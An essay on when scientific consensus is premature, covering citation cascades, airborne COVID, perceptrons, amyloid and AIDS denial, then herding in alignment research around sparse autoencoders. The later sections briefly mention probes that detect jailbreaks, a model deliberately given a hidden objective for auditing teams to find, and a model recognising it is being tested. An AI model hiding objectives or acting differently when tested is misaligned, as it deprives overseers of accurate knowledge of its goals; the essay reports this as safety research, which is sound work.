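Scientific papers cite the work they rely on, so an outsider can sometimes trace a belief back to its evidence, which nobody inside an information cascade can do. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced a claim about sporadic inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. At least 200 papers had stated that patients' muscle fibres produce beta-amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein damages the fibres.

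Greenberg, a neurologist, collected all 242 English-language papers in the PubMed database that discussed the claim, along with the 675 citations they made about it. He compared four experimental papers that supported it with six that weakened or contradicted it. All four supportive papers came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Three of the six critical papers came from independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients between them. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and no more than five in any of the others, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres.

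Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to these ten. Nobody had refuted the other six, but later authors mostly left them out. Two of the six came from the same laboratory as the supportive four. Its members never again cited one of those two papers, though they cited other experimental papers on the protein 104 times.

The claim spread mainly through review articles. Greenberg counted the chains of citations supporting it, and 95% of them ran through four reviews by a single research group, none of which contained new data. Later papers also cited some guesses as facts. For example, one paper suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes", and a later one cited it to support the statement that they do come first. Greenberg also obtained copies of nine funded grant proposals that relied on the claim, and eight had similar faults.

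Greenberg studied how the belief spread and did no experiments to test whether it was true. He also chose a single claim and did most of the reading himself. He had no well-founded claim for comparison, so it's unclear how lopsided the citations to a true claim would be. Specialists were still debating the disease years later, when Benveniste, Stenzel and colleagues argued in *Amyloid deposits and inflammatory infiltrates in sporadic inclusion body myositis* (2015) that inflammation comes before degeneration. Greenberg suggests that the belief may have been an information cascade. That fits authors who never came across the contrary data, but it can't explain why people who had produced some of that data didn't mention it.

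### Do independent teams get it right more often?

Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, tested whether a claim is less likely to replicate when one group supplies most of the support for it. They compared 51,292 published claims that a drug increases or decreases the activity of a gene with results from LINCS L1000, an automated programme of experiments that had measured the same drugs and genes without regard to what anyone had published. They counted a claim as replicated if the automated experiments showed an effect in the same direction.

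By that test, 56% of the claims replicated, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Many of the measured effects varied with the type of cell or the dose. Among those that were consistent across conditions, 60% replicated. Claims with about seven supporting papers beat chance by 45.5%, compared with 19% for claims that mostly rested on a single paper. Agreement in this literature is therefore evidence that a claim will replicate.

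How strongly agreement supports a claim depends on who is agreeing. Danchev and colleagues examined 2,493 claims that at least two papers supported. They called a community centralised if a few people had written most of the papers on a claim. The odds that a claim would replicate were about a third as high in the most centralised communities as in the least (an odds ratio of 0.36). The odds were about six times as high when the supporting papers shared no authors as when they shared all of them, and shared methods lowered the odds by a similar amount. A claim supported by many papers from a centralised community was about as likely to replicate as a claim supported by only one paper.

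Pairs of papers that shared an author also agreed on the direction of the effect 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for pairs that didn't. But agreement between overlapping teams was weaker evidence for the finding, as one would expect if their errors were correlated.

The study shows a correlation, and the automated experiments have errors of their own. Independent teams may also be drawn to effects that are easy to reproduce, in which case their support would be a sign that a claim is true but wouldn't have made it more reliable. This difference matters to a funder who hopes to improve a field by breaking up its large collaborations, but not to someone who only wants to know which claims to trust.

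### What happens after a leading scientist dies?

A dominant scientist may affect which claims get tested. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Studies of major scientific revolutions have found little support for the idea that older scientists accept new theories more slowly. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) asked the narrower question of who works on a subject after its leading figure dies.

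"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" examines 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. It uses the wording and keywords of papers to identify the 3,076 small subfields where they had been publishing, and compares these with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive. After a scientist's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years, the increase had offset the decrease.

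The extra papers were cited unusually often. The number among the most-cited 1% of papers from their year rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter didn't rise. Most of the extra papers came from outsiders who had done little or no work in the subfield before, not from the star's established rivals. They addressed the subfield's usual questions but drew on more recent work and on work from outside the subfield.

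Stars don't seem to have kept outsiders out deliberately. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that review grants for the US National Institutes of Health, and only three had been journal editors. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge such a prominent figure, since outsiders' output rose more where the star had been more eminent. Some evidence also suggests that a star's collaborators could keep outsiders out of a subfield. Where more of them had served on grant panels, outsiders' output didn't rise, though there were few such subfields and the estimate is imprecise.

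This is good evidence that eminent people affect what others choose to study, but weaker evidence that their fields had been wrong. The outsiders' papers mostly didn't overturn what researchers in the subfield believed. The outsiders also didn't publish more in total, because they had moved from other subjects, which presumably lost something. Azoulay and colleagues say the stars had probably done more good than harm over their careers, and they warn against applying the results to sciences with a different structure, such as pure mathematics or particle physics.

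### Do large fields get stuck?

Chu and Evans (2021) argue in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* that a field becomes less likely to move past its old ideas as it grows, even though more people can try more things. Readers who face too many new papers rely on well-known ones to make sense of them, and new ideas arrive and compete for attention so quickly that none holds it for long.

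"Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science" (2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. The ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers has a correlation of 0.25 with the next year's ranking when the field publishes 1,000 papers a year, and 0.74 when it publishes 100,000. When electrical engineering grew from 10,000 papers a year to 100,000, the share of citations going to its top 1% of papers rose from 8.6% to 16.7%, and the share going to the bottom half fell from 43.7% to about 20%.

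Fields also get older as they grow, and an older field may have settled on a few papers because they are right. Chu and Evans can't exclude this directly, but they estimate in their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that a tenfold increase in size stabilises the top 50 about as much as 15 years of ageing does. Individual researchers also cite the most famous papers more often when their field is larger, so a new generation with different habits can't be the whole explanation.

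Their most striking result is also the most doubtful. They report that 49% of new papers are "disruptive" in small fields but only 13% in the largest. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without citing its references. But reference lists have grown much longer, so a later paper is more likely to cite something on them by coincidence. In simulations, *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) found that longer lists alone could produce a decline in disruption as large as the one observed over time.

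Other evidence points in a different direction. *The Gerontocratization of Science* (2024) found that new papers attract more citations in their first two years than they used to, and that fewer go uncited. However, its model predicts that very rapid growth can lead to stagnation. The economist Joshua Graff Zivin, one of the three researchers who studied the deaths of star scientists, told Axios for *New ideas are struggling to emerge from the sea of science* (2021) that it is still unclear how to define novelty, or even a field.

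Citations also can't show what nobody has studied. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* found highly promising human genes that researchers could have studied with existing tools but hadn't. Alignment is still a small field, so the large volume of papers Chu and Evans describe is unlikely to be its main problem, and the influence of a few prominent people could matter much sooner.

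### Airborne COVID-19

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) announced that the virus that causes COVID-19 was not airborne, except during certain medical procedures, and called claims to the contrary misinformation. It said people caught the virus from surfaces or from large droplets that fall to the ground near an infected person. It acknowledged in April 2021 that floating particles were important, but its website did not plainly describe the virus as airborne until that December.

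The dissenters already had good evidence in early 2020. Aerosol scientists knew that particles up to about 100 microns across can dry out and float, but medical guidance commonly put the limit at 5 microns. That March, 61 people, one of them already ill, attended a choir practice in Washington state, and as many as 52 of the others caught COVID-19. In July, 239 scientists supported an open letter asking health authorities to take airborne spread seriously.

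The strongest evidence for droplets was that people mostly caught the disease at close range. But floating particles are also most concentrated near the person who breathes them out, just as cigarette smoke is thickest near the smoker. Both theories predicted this pattern, so researchers couldn't use it to tell which was right.

*What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) traces this mistake to the American health official Charles Chapin. For centuries most doctors had blamed disease on bad air, and they had been wrong about cholera and malaria. In 1910 Chapin complained that he couldn't teach people to guard against infection by contact while they believed the air was full of germs. He had little evidence that common diseases spread through the air, and he treated that lack of evidence as a reason to rule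 it out. His emphasis on contact did reduce infections in a new hospital, and he later became president of the American Public Health Association.

After that, the field demanded much stronger evidence for airborne spread than for droplet spread. To show that tuberculosis was airborne, researchers piped air from a hospital ward to 150 guinea pigs for two years. About three a month became infected, while none did in a second group whose air had passed under germ-killing ultraviolet light. The result, published in 1962, persuaded the field only about tuberculosis. Doctors kept classifying other diseases as droplet-borne without any comparable experiment, and measles kept that label into the 1980s.

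Experiments designed by people who already believed in droplet transmission couldn't correct the mistake. The epidemiologist Alexander Langmuir and his colleagues found that soldiers fell ill less often in less crowded barracks. They took this as support for droplets because they had assumed that an airborne disease would spread through a whole room regardless of distance.

Several of the people who wrote this history were leading dissenters, so it is partly an account by the side that prevailed. They acknowledge other explanations, including the cost of ventilation and shortages of protective masks. Soumya Swaminathan, then the WHO's outgoing chief scientist, agreed with their main point. The Independent's *World Health Organisation chief admits key error* reports that she said the organisation should have called the virus airborne much earlier "based on the available evidence". In the interview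 reprinted by Medical Brief, she added that the WHO had talked about masks and ventilation but had not said forcefully that the virus was airborne, and that its technical departments wrote the guidelines. Jimenez and colleagues think earlier acceptance would have led to better masks, more time outdoors, and less money spent on disinfecting surfaces and putting up plastic screens.

### Neural networks after the perceptron

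In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned from examples, and newspapers predicted machines that would walk, talk and be conscious. Rival researchers thought these predictions absurd. Most of them favoured symbolic AI, which programs a computer with explicit rules and symbols.

A single-layer perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total is greater than some threshold *t*. It can't even learn to recognise when exactly one of two inputs is on:

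1. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the answer should be no, so *t* must be at least 0.
2. With only one input on, the answer should be yes, so each weight must be greater than *t*.
3. With both on, the total is then greater than 2*t*, and so greater than *t*. The perceptron answers yes when it should answer no.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved much more general limits of this kind in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). A second layer solves the problem above. One unit fires when at least one input is on, another fires when both are, and a third outputs yes if only the first fires. Rosenblatt knew that extra layers helped and had experimented with them, but he had no reliable way to train them. Minsky and Papert reported an "intuitive judgment" that the extension to more layers was "sterile", but they had no proof that such training was impossible, and they said that confirming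 or rejecting their judgment was an important research problem.

Many people nevertheless concluded from the book that neural networks were a dead end. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, in a 1996 study of the controversy, argues that this reading won because symbolic AI was becoming the established approach and gaining funding and authority as a result. A few researchers kept working on neural networks. Paul Werbos described a way to train networks with several layers in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but the method attracted little attention until 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how much such networks could learn.

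Neural networks then fell out of favour again, with better reason. By around 2000, other methods often did as well or better on the small data sets available, and were easier to analyse. Neural networks began to do better than these methods once researchers had much larger data sets and faster chips. In a 2012 contest to label photographs, a deep neural network failed to include the right label among its five guesses 15.3% of the time, while the runner-up failed 26.2% of the time. Deep neural networks now underlie nearly all leading AI systems.

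It is hard to say how far the earlier consensus set the field back. The computers of 1970 couldn't have trained a useful deep network even if everyone had believed in the idea, so the sceptics were right that it wouldn't deliver much soon. Their mistake was to conclude that it never would. Alignment researchers mostly test their methods on systems much weaker than the ones they worry about, so they can easily make the same kind of mistake, either by dismissing a method that would work on stronger systems or by trusting one that would fail on them.

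### The amyloid hypothesis of Alzheimer's disease

The claim about muscle disease got much of its appeal from a better-supported one, the amyloid hypothesis, which dates from the early 1990s. According to this hypothesis, deposits of beta-amyloid in the brain lead to tangles of another protein, then to the death of nerve cells, and finally to dementia.

The genetic evidence is strong. Rare mutations that affect how the body makes beta-amyloid cause early-onset Alzheimer's disease. People with Down's syndrome, who have an extra copy of the gene for the protein's precursor, usually develop the same brain changes by middle age. A rare variant found in Iceland reduces production of beta-amyloid and protects against the disease.

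There were also reasons for doubt. *Cited references and Medical Subject Headings (MeSH) as two different knowledge representations* quotes a summary by Reitz, who notes that the deposits and tangles may develop independently, that both may be products of the disease rather than its cause, and that trials of drugs aimed at amyloid had been inconclusive. Several more large trials failed over the following years.

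Critics say the hypothesis kept out its rivals. In 2019 Sharon Begley reported in STAT, a medical news outlet, on interviews with more than two dozen scientists who had worked on other ideas. They said believers in amyloid had influenced who got published, funded and promoted. Their accounts agree, but they were on the losing side, and scientists whose grant applications are rejected can't easily tell whether their ideas were unfashionable or weak. In 2024 *Nature* retracted a famous 2006 paper on one form of the protein because of manipulated images, but the genetic evidence doesn't depend on that paper.

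Then two antibodies that clear amyloid from the brain did slow the disease. In a trial of lecanemab with 1,795 people, published in 2022, patients on the drug worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale over 18 months, compared with 1.66 for those on a placebo, a 27% slower decline. A trial of donanemab with 1,736 people reported a similar benefit in 2023. Both drugs can cause swelling or bleeding in the brain, and some doctors doubt that patients or their families would notice a difference of less than half a point.

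The trials make it hard to argue that amyloid is merely a by-product, but they don't settle whether it deserved so much of the field's effort for thirty years. We would expect a small benefit if amyloid is one cause among several, but also if it is the main cause and doctors are treating it too late. The critics could be right about the funding even if the hypothesis is largely true, and nobody knows what the neglected ideas would have produced with more money.

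### When the dissenter was wrong

A capable scientist who opposes a consensus can also be wrong, as Peter Duesberg was about AIDS. He was a molecular biologist at Berkeley, a member of the US National Academy of Sciences and an expert on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, so he could have given an impressive answer to Lewis's question, "How are you better?" In 1987 he argued that HIV was harmless and could not be the cause of AIDS. He later blamed the disease on recreational drugs and on AZT, the first drug approved to treat HIV.

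Some of his objections were reasonable at the time. HIV seemed to be active in too few blood cells to destroy a patient's immune system, and people often stayed well for years after infection. The journal *Science* printed a debate between him and defenders of the consensus in 1988. In 1993 two teams reported finding what he had said was missing, large amounts of the virus, in patients' lymph nodes, including during the years when they seemed healthy.

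The most direct test of whether HIV causes AIDS compared people with haemophilia who had caught HIV from contaminated clotting products with those who had not. Both groups had the same underlying illness and similar treatment. A 1995 study of British patients found that, among those with severe haemophilia, about 8 in 1,000 uninfected people died each year, while the rate among infected people had risen to 81 in 1,000 by the early 1990s. Drug combinations designed to block HIV then came into wide use, and the US death rate from AIDS fell by almost half between 1996 and 1997.

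Duesberg didn't change his mind. In 2000 President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa, who also doubted the consensus, appointed him and other dissenters to an advisory panel alongside mainstream scientists. The government delayed providing antiretroviral drugs. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated in 2008 that the delay had led to more than 330,000 deaths by the end of 2005. They compared the number of people South Africa treated with the number it could feasibly have treated, using Botswana and Namibia as a guide. Duesberg was only one influence on Mbeki. The toll is terrible by any plausible estimate, though the exact number depends on how many people the government could have treated.

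People remember dissenters who turned out to be right better than those who were wrong. Suppose 1,000 scientists reject a consensus and 20 of them are right. If later writers mention 15 of those 20 but only 10 of the 980 who were wrong, then 60% of the dissenters readers hear about were right, even though only 2% of all the dissenters were. The history by Jimenez and colleagues retells two of the most celebrated cases, those of John Snow (cholera) and Ignaz Semmelweis (handwashing), who were both attacking the belief that disease travels through the air.

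Some dissenters are also forgotten because nobody ever found out that they were right. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* distinguishes false findings that a field accepts, such as the idea that stress causes stomach ulcers, from valid findings that it ignores. Historians can list the false findings once someone corrects them, but they may never learn of the valid ones that were ignored. We therefore can't work out from famous cases how often dissenters are right, and the true share could be higher than it looks.

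### What agreement makes possible

Thomas Kuhn thought early agreement was one of the main reasons sciences progress. Researchers who share a paradigm don't have to defend their foundations in every paper, so they can build expensive instruments and spend years on problems that outsiders would find trivial. He wrote that a paradigm forces scientists to study some part of nature "in a detail and depth that would otherwise be unimaginable."

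Scientists also have to persist when something doesn't fit. Kuhn's example is the Moon's orbit. For about sixty years after Newton's first calculation, his theory predicted only half of the observed drift in the Moon's closest point to Earth. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but hardly anyone took them seriously. In 1750 the mathematician Alexis Clairaut showed that the law was correct and the calculation had been wrong. Physicists would have lost a very good theory if they had abandoned it at the first serious discrepancy. *How should novelty be valued in science?* uses Kuhn's point to criticize modern biology. It argues that rewards for novelty encourage scientists to use any anomaly to discredit a rival's new idea before anyone has had time to develop it.

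Even Karl Popper, who saw criticism as central to science, thought some dogmatism was useful, because people who give in to criticism too easily never find out how strong their theories are. *On Disciplinary Fragmentation and Scientific Progress* supports part of this argument with a simulation, in which a discipline that split into separate schools made slower progress. But disagreement within a school helped, and the simulated scientists did worst when they listened only to people who already thought much like them.

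Kuhn's argument applies best when the agreement follows a real success. Newton's theory had already explained the orbits of the planets when it failed to account for the Moon's motion, and astronomers kept measuring the discrepancy and working on it. The belief about amyloid in muscle followed no comparable success, and its supporters didn't work on the anomalies. Kuhn also thought a paradigm helps bring about its own replacement, because people with precise expectations notice when something goes wrong. That can happen only if they report what they notice.

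### Telling sound agreement from premature agreement

How quickly a field agrees doesn't show whether it is right. Most researchers accepted HIV as the cause of AIDS within a few years of the virus's discovery, and they were right, while the droplet theory failed after more than a century. The dissenter's credentials don't help much either, since Rosenblatt and Duesberg were both accomplished scientists who faced a large and confident majority.

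How a field treats contrary evidence is more informative. Virologists answered Duesberg in print and then went looking for the missing virus, whereas papers on muscle amyloid omitted the contrary results. An outsider could have noticed the omission years before anyone knew the truth by looking up who cited the critical papers. A dissenter's complaint of being ignored is much weaker evidence, because Duesberg made it too, and people may stop replying to someone they have already answered.

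It also helps to ask whether the evidence would have looked different if the consensus were false. If HIV were harmless, infected haemophiliacs should not have died ten times as often as the uninfected. But people would have caught COVID-19 mostly at close range under either theory, and a proof about one layer of a neural network would be valid whether or not deeper networks worked. In both of those cases the majority drew too strong a conclusion from real evidence. A related warning sign, as with the guinea pigs, is that a field demands far stronger proof from one side than it asked of the other.

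Independent support also matters, as Danchev and colleagues found in research on drugs and genes. The evidence that HIV causes AIDS came from virology, the histories of haemophiliacs and transfusion recipients, and drug trials. For the conclusion to be false, these would have had to go wrong in unrelated ways, whereas four papers from one laboratory could all be wrong for the same reason.

Nobody has tested whether people who look for these signs in advance can pick out the mistaken consensuses, and the signs are easy to find once the outcome is known. They are also mixed in the case of Alzheimer's disease. The genetic evidence for amyloid was independent of the laboratories that promoted it, and its supporters ran trials that could have failed and often did. But researchers with other ideas reported that they couldn't get the money to test them. The field may have had good reason to agree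 that amyloid matters, but it agreed too early that nearly everyone should work on it.

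## Has alignment research herded?

Historians can judge the droplet theory partly because they know how it turned out, but alignment researchers mostly don't know this about their own methods, since nobody has tried them on systems much stronger than today's. They can still see which work has attracted many people, and in one case a very popular tool did badly in a fair test. Popularity alone doesn't prove herding, because people also choose good problems independently.

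### Where the researchers are

The broadest count, published in July 2026, covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted since 2019. A language model read each title and abstract and classed 2,328 papers as AI safety. They made up 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026, excluding that year's NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

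| Topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting misleading inputs) | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find their faults) | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising more capable systems) | 164 | 7% |
| Eleven other topics | 267 | 11% |

Interpretability is the most common topic, but it doesn't dominate. Two safety papers picked at random have about one chance in six of sharing a topic, the same as if the field had six equally sized topics. But the topics are broad, so researchers could be herding within one of them. Conference papers also leave out much of what alignment researchers write, which appears on forums, in company reports or as preprints. The count includes only nine papers on AI control, which aims to keep people safe even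 from a system that is working against them. It includes only five on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misbehave to study them.

A dominant funder could also cause herding. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, is acknowledged in 120 of the safety papers, and the next philanthropic funder in only ten. But those 120 are about a twentieth of the total. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to a safety organisation or funder on the compilers' list, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026, so most of the growth has come from outside the original community. The compilers think they missed about a tenth of the affiliations, which is too few to change that conclusion. Researchers outside the community can still copy fashionable methods, even without shared funding.

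A history compiled in 2026 follows 18 research directions through 323 events, such as foundings, grants and publications. It shows one large shift across the field, with philosophical foundations and strategy falling from 67% of events up to 2013 to 6% from 2024 to mid-2026, while technical safety work rose to about 60%. These percentages are rough because the early figure comes from only nine events and the compiler documented recent years more thoroughly. An obvious cause of the shift besides imitation is that people could run experiments on large language models once they existed.

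Other figures in the history are evidence against herding. Founders started a record 24 organisations in 2024, many of them tiny groups with a single speciality. But new organisations don't guarantee new ideas if their founders all trained in the same few places. Government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Interpretability received only about $1 million of the $764 million in grants that the history itemises, so grants can hardly explain its popularity. Salaries at AI companies might explain it, but the history leaves those out.

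*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined co-authorship within and between AI safety and AI ethics, a neighbouring field that concentrates on present harms such as biased systems. The study covered 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, labelled by keywords. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Chains of up to five co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs of researchers from different fields, compared with the 21.5% that random labels would have given.

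Roytburg and Miller warn that the connection depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains between the camps. But most of this concentration reflects how co-authorship works in general, since the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random. Their keywords also placed about half of these best-connected authors in neither pure camp. The study leaves out preprints and forum posts, and co-authorship data doesn't show who reads whose work without collaborating. A divide between two fields also isn't herding within either. The divide may even help if researchers in the two fields make different mistakes and hear each other's objections.

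*What holds AI safety together?*, a study by doctoral students in social science, maps co-authorship among the 1,815 people who wrote 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. More than 95% of them are linked, directly or through a chain of co-authors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish more papers than any university but are less central in the network, which suggests that their researchers work mostly with one another. People with several affiliations make up less than 10% of all authors but over 60% of those who do most to link different groups. This result is partly due to the method, because only someone with two or more papers in the sample can connect two sets of co-authors, and people with more papers have more chances to list a second affiliation.

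The students chose the 200 papers by hand, starting from what practitioners consider the canon, and asked readers to criticise the choice. One commenter pointed out that MATS, a fellowship programme, had by itself contributed to about 185 papers. Such programmes borrow mentors from universities, which could make universities look more central than they are. Sampling well-known papers will also tend to make the field look closely connected.

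### The rise of sparse autoencoders

None of these datasets shows why researchers chose their topics. The history of one tool, the sparse autoencoder, gives more evidence of their reasons because its users argued about it in public.

Each neuron in a neural network produces a number, and early interpretability researchers hoped to work out what each one responds to. In one image model, they found a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata recalls a 2023 Anthropic study of a small model in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for clarity. That same year, a project he started at OpenAI could explain about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

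The leading explanation was superposition. On this view, a network has more concepts to store than neurons to store them in, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them again. It takes the list of numbers *x* that describes a model's activity at one point, turns it into a much longer list *f*, and then tries to rebuild *x* from *f*:

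$$f = \max(0,\; Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Vf + c$$

Training adjusts *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* to make this sum as small as possible:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises a poor copy. The second penalises every entry of *f* that is above zero, so the autoencoder learns to describe each moment with a handful of entries out of thousands. Researchers call the entries "latents" and hope each will stand for one concept a person can recognise, but the training rewards only accurate copies and short descriptions.

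In October 2023 Anthropic reported promising results on a model with a single layer. In May 2024 it extracted millions of latents from a commercial model, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified that latent, the model kept bringing up the bridge in its answers. That July, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large free collection of trained autoencoders, so people without much computing power could do this research too.

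Insiders knew that the tool had weaknesses. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) reported that when the autoencoder's copy replaces a model's activity at a single point, the model usually predicts text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq thought many people outside interpretability didn't realise this, partly because papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small. Leo Gao, who had trained autoencoders at OpenAI, basically agreed. Nanda thought the claim seemed true, though hard to quantify, and added that nobody knew how to evaluate an autoencoder's quality. Unlike people in an information cascade, these researchers published their private evidence, and they seem to have kept working on the tool as a gamble whose risks they understood.

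Early in 2025 a paper reported that sparse autoencoders trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, scored about as well on an automated test of clarity as those trained on networks that had learned something. People compared it to a brain-imaging study that had found "activity" in a dead salmon. A self-described outsider asked on LessWrong how seriously to take the result. This person estimated that half of all mechanistic interpretability work was on sparse autoencoders, and wrote that "it seems unlikely to me that so many talented people went astray".

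Several replies defended the tool with specific reasons. The automated test favours latents that respond to a single word because they are easy to describe, and such latents also appear in random networks. Anthropic had made the same comparison in 2023 and could make little sense of the random network's other latents. One reply conceded that the field might have gone astray, but said the paper gave no reason to think so. These replies were better evidence than the outsider's head count, because a hundred talented people who all start from superposition and use the same tool provide far fewer than a hundred separate judgements of it.

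### The test against linear probes

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published a test of autoencoders that anyone could score. They reasoned that if autoencoders would one day help with ambitious goals, such as catching a deceptive model, they should already help with something simpler. They chose detecting when a user wants help with something harmful, even when the request uses a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training.

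The rival method was a linear probe, which learns from labelled examples how to weight each number in the model's activity, then adds up the results. Smith and colleagues trained both methods on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others, which included jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. They also added harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous prompt. They expected the autoencoder to do better on the new material, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to rely on accidental clues.

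The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe restricted to one latent couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe with about 20 latents could fit them, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new material. Further training on conversations closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe that read the autoencoder's copy instead of the original activity also did worse, which suggests the copy loses something relevant.

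Before the test began, Smith and colleagues used the autoencoders to discover that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket, and they removed these differences. Otherwise the linear probe might have learned to detect brackets, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders, which lost. The team thinks it could plausibly have found the differences in other ways, given more time.

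The team wouldn't have changed course because of this result alone, but other groups had also got poor results when using autoencoders to find concepts, remove knowledge and steer behaviour. The few clear successes mostly came from narrow or contrived settings. The team cut back its work on improving autoencoders and speculated that the field was "over-invested" in them. It thought the large investment had made most sense when autoencoders might still have transformed the rest of interpretability.

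The team tried to keep the same announcement from causing an overcorrection. It denied that autoencoders were useless or that everyone should stop working on them, and it pointed out that fundamental flaws are hard to tell from fixable ones. Anyone who had adopted autoencoders because prominent teams used them might also drop them because one such team did, and that mistake would be harder to correct.

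Some researchers kept using sparse autoencoders. Also in March 2025, Anthropic researchers reported hiding an objective in a model and challenging four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes work from its fellowship programme that calls the autoencoders a "valuable tool" and proposes a version that averages over a whole turn of conversation.

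### A challenge to the premise

Linear probes cast doubt on whether autoencoders were useful, and in October 2026 Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, questioned the reason for building them. In 2019 he and Chris Olah had studied a car detector in an image model whose signal seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Their account of it introduced superposition to the field. Cammarata writes that this was the only such circuit they showed and the only one he has seen, and that he knows of no other published example. He now thinks they misread it and that the network was combining features in an ordinary way.

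He retrained the image model with modern improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. He had once found almost no neurons he could interpret in its last layer, but 99% to 100% of them are now easy to interpret. In a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and estimated that about 90% of these sides have one main function. He warns that this figure depends on the choice of thresholds.

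This partly resembles the muscle-disease literature that Greenberg traced, in which hundreds of papers relied on four from one laboratory. But researchers had further reasons to give up on single neurons in language models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists three: neurons fire on many unrelated inputs, the way a model represents a concept seems to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap re-examined all three by looking at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. What a neuron added also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

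Other results are more mixed. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire found that one model lost little accuracy when only its strongest neurons were kept for each word or word fragment, about 7.8% of those tested. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same standard to 23 open models. The share of neurons needed fell as models got larger, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, so a person trying to follow its computation would have much more to read.

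Reactions to Cammarata's essay were more extreme than the evidence justified. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history. Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works.

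If Cammarata is right, the worst effect of the years spent on autoencoders was that few people studied neurons with better tools. Shone and Dunlap note that few interpretability tools today are built on neurons. But the challenge came from one of the people who introduced the original idea, and other researchers were checking parts of it within weeks. Fields that have settled on something for bad reasons don't usually respond so quickly. Enthusiasm for the essay could still start a new rush before those checks are finished.

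### Two leading teams change direction

By December 2025 Google DeepMind's team, led by Nanda, who had once nearly left the field over the choice of a research direction, had reconsidered its broader approach. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda and seven colleagues, announced a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering, the attempt to reconstruct in full how a network works. The team would instead choose problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, prefer those it was especially suited to solve, and measure its progress by experiment. In an accompanying talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda used an example from Anthropic, whose researchers had studied how a Claude model recognises that it is being tested. Simple adjustments to the model's activity had worked better than complex methods.

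Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. This had proved difficult, and over the past year the team had shifted towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

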